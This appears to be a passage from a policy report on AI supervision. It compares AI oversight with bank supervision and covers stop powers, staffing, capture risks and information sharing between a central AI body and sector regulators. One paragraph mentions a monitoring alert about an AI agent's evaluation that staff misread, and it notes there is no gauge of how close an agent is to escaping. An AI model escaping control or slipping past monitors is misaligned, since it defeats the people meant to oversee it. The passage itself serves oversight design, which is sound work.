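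None of the assessors can order a developer to stop. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure to connect them. They would treat a power to stop as real only after someone had used it or tested it under independent observation. They also want developers to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it, which would show whether a supervisor was falling behind.

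Bank supervision has a mixed record. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference presentation on recent research, reports that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail. Their ratings reflect public data, but examiners add their own information, which is more valuable when they visit banks on site. Yet Harvard professor Tarullo (2026) reports that after three American banks failed, nearly everyone, including the banking agencies, assigned considerable blame to supervision. Both can be true because a supervisor can notice a problem and still fail to make the bank fix it in time.

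The July incidents show how that could happen at an AI company. A supervisor who saw OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June could have objected when the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, but might also have misread the alert, as the staff did. Bank examiners can at least look at losses and capital, but AI supervisors have no comparable measure of how close an agent is to escaping. The law would therefore need to specify which warnings require a developer to pause while someone investigates.

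Continuous supervision also requires many people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest American banking groups. At the same rate:

6 developers × 15 to 20 supervisors = 90 to 120 supervisors

The AI Office has 72 people in its compliance and safety teams, who also have other work. A government could afford 120 supervisors, but it would have to find people with the right skills. The supervisors would also need their own AI tools to read the enormous records that agents produce. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a financial stability research centre, gives financial authorities similar advice because AI can work too fast for purely human supervision.

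Close contact increases the danger of capture, especially if a supervisor hopes for a much better-paid job at the company. The United States makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they examined. Wills also warns that supervisors may make arbitrary decisions and that their access to confidential information makes them a target for hackers. Supervisors would reduce the risk from hackers if they inspected sensitive material on the developer's premises instead of keeping copies.

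Governments can weaken supervision without repealing any law. *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* (Seru, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has begun cutting staff and raising the threshold for enforcement. Requiring an AI developer to accept supervisors would likewise achieve little if a new government sent very few.

### Information a mixed system needs

A mixed system can give a central body power over developers and leave uses of AI to sector regulators. The EU has come closest to this, and its division of responsibilities suits the different kinds of expertise. But Gardhouse and colleagues warned that the division could delay action against AI agents. They also think that the AI Act's reliance on industry self-regulation and its level of government resources are poorly suited to agents.

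Suppose a bank, a hospital and a homework app all use the same model, and the developer releases an update that sometimes drops the last item from a long list. The bank's summary omits a debt, the hospital's letter omits an allergy, and the app omits a question. If a nurse notices the missing allergy before the patient goes home, each sector's regulator may record only a minor fault.

To connect the three cases, the central body would need the following from sector regulators:

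- the name and version of the model, which each company would have to record;
- the date and a description of the fault, in a common format;
- reports of near misses as well as actual harm;
- any filters, tools or further training that the company had added, since one of these might have caused the fault.

With this information, the central body could see three similar faults within days of one update. It could ask the developer to reproduce the problem and restore the earlier version while it found the cause. It would also have to send information in the other direction:

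- a warning that names the affected version and explains how to recognise the fault;
- the changes in each major update, and when they took effect;
- test results that matter to the sector, with enough detail to show how far to trust them;
- the developer's plan for a repair, and confirmation that it worked.

The bank's supervisor and the hospital regulator could then act without knowing how to retrain the model. The supervisor could tell other banks to check every summary since that Monday. Because a missing allergy is more dangerous than a missing homework question, the hospital regulator could tell hospitals to immediately stop using the model for discharge letters.

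Current laws obstruct much of this exchange. British law restricts what Ofcom can pass on, and some EU officials need a company's consent to use its information under a different law. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Legislation could allow regulators to share this material for safety purposes and punish them if they leak it. Regulators could leave out details the recipient doesn't need. For example, a hospital regulator needs to know that a model can attack a certain type of medical device, but not the instructions for the attack.

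A mixed system also needs deadlines for deciding who will act, and they need to be shorter than the four months the AI Office may take to answer a national authority's request.
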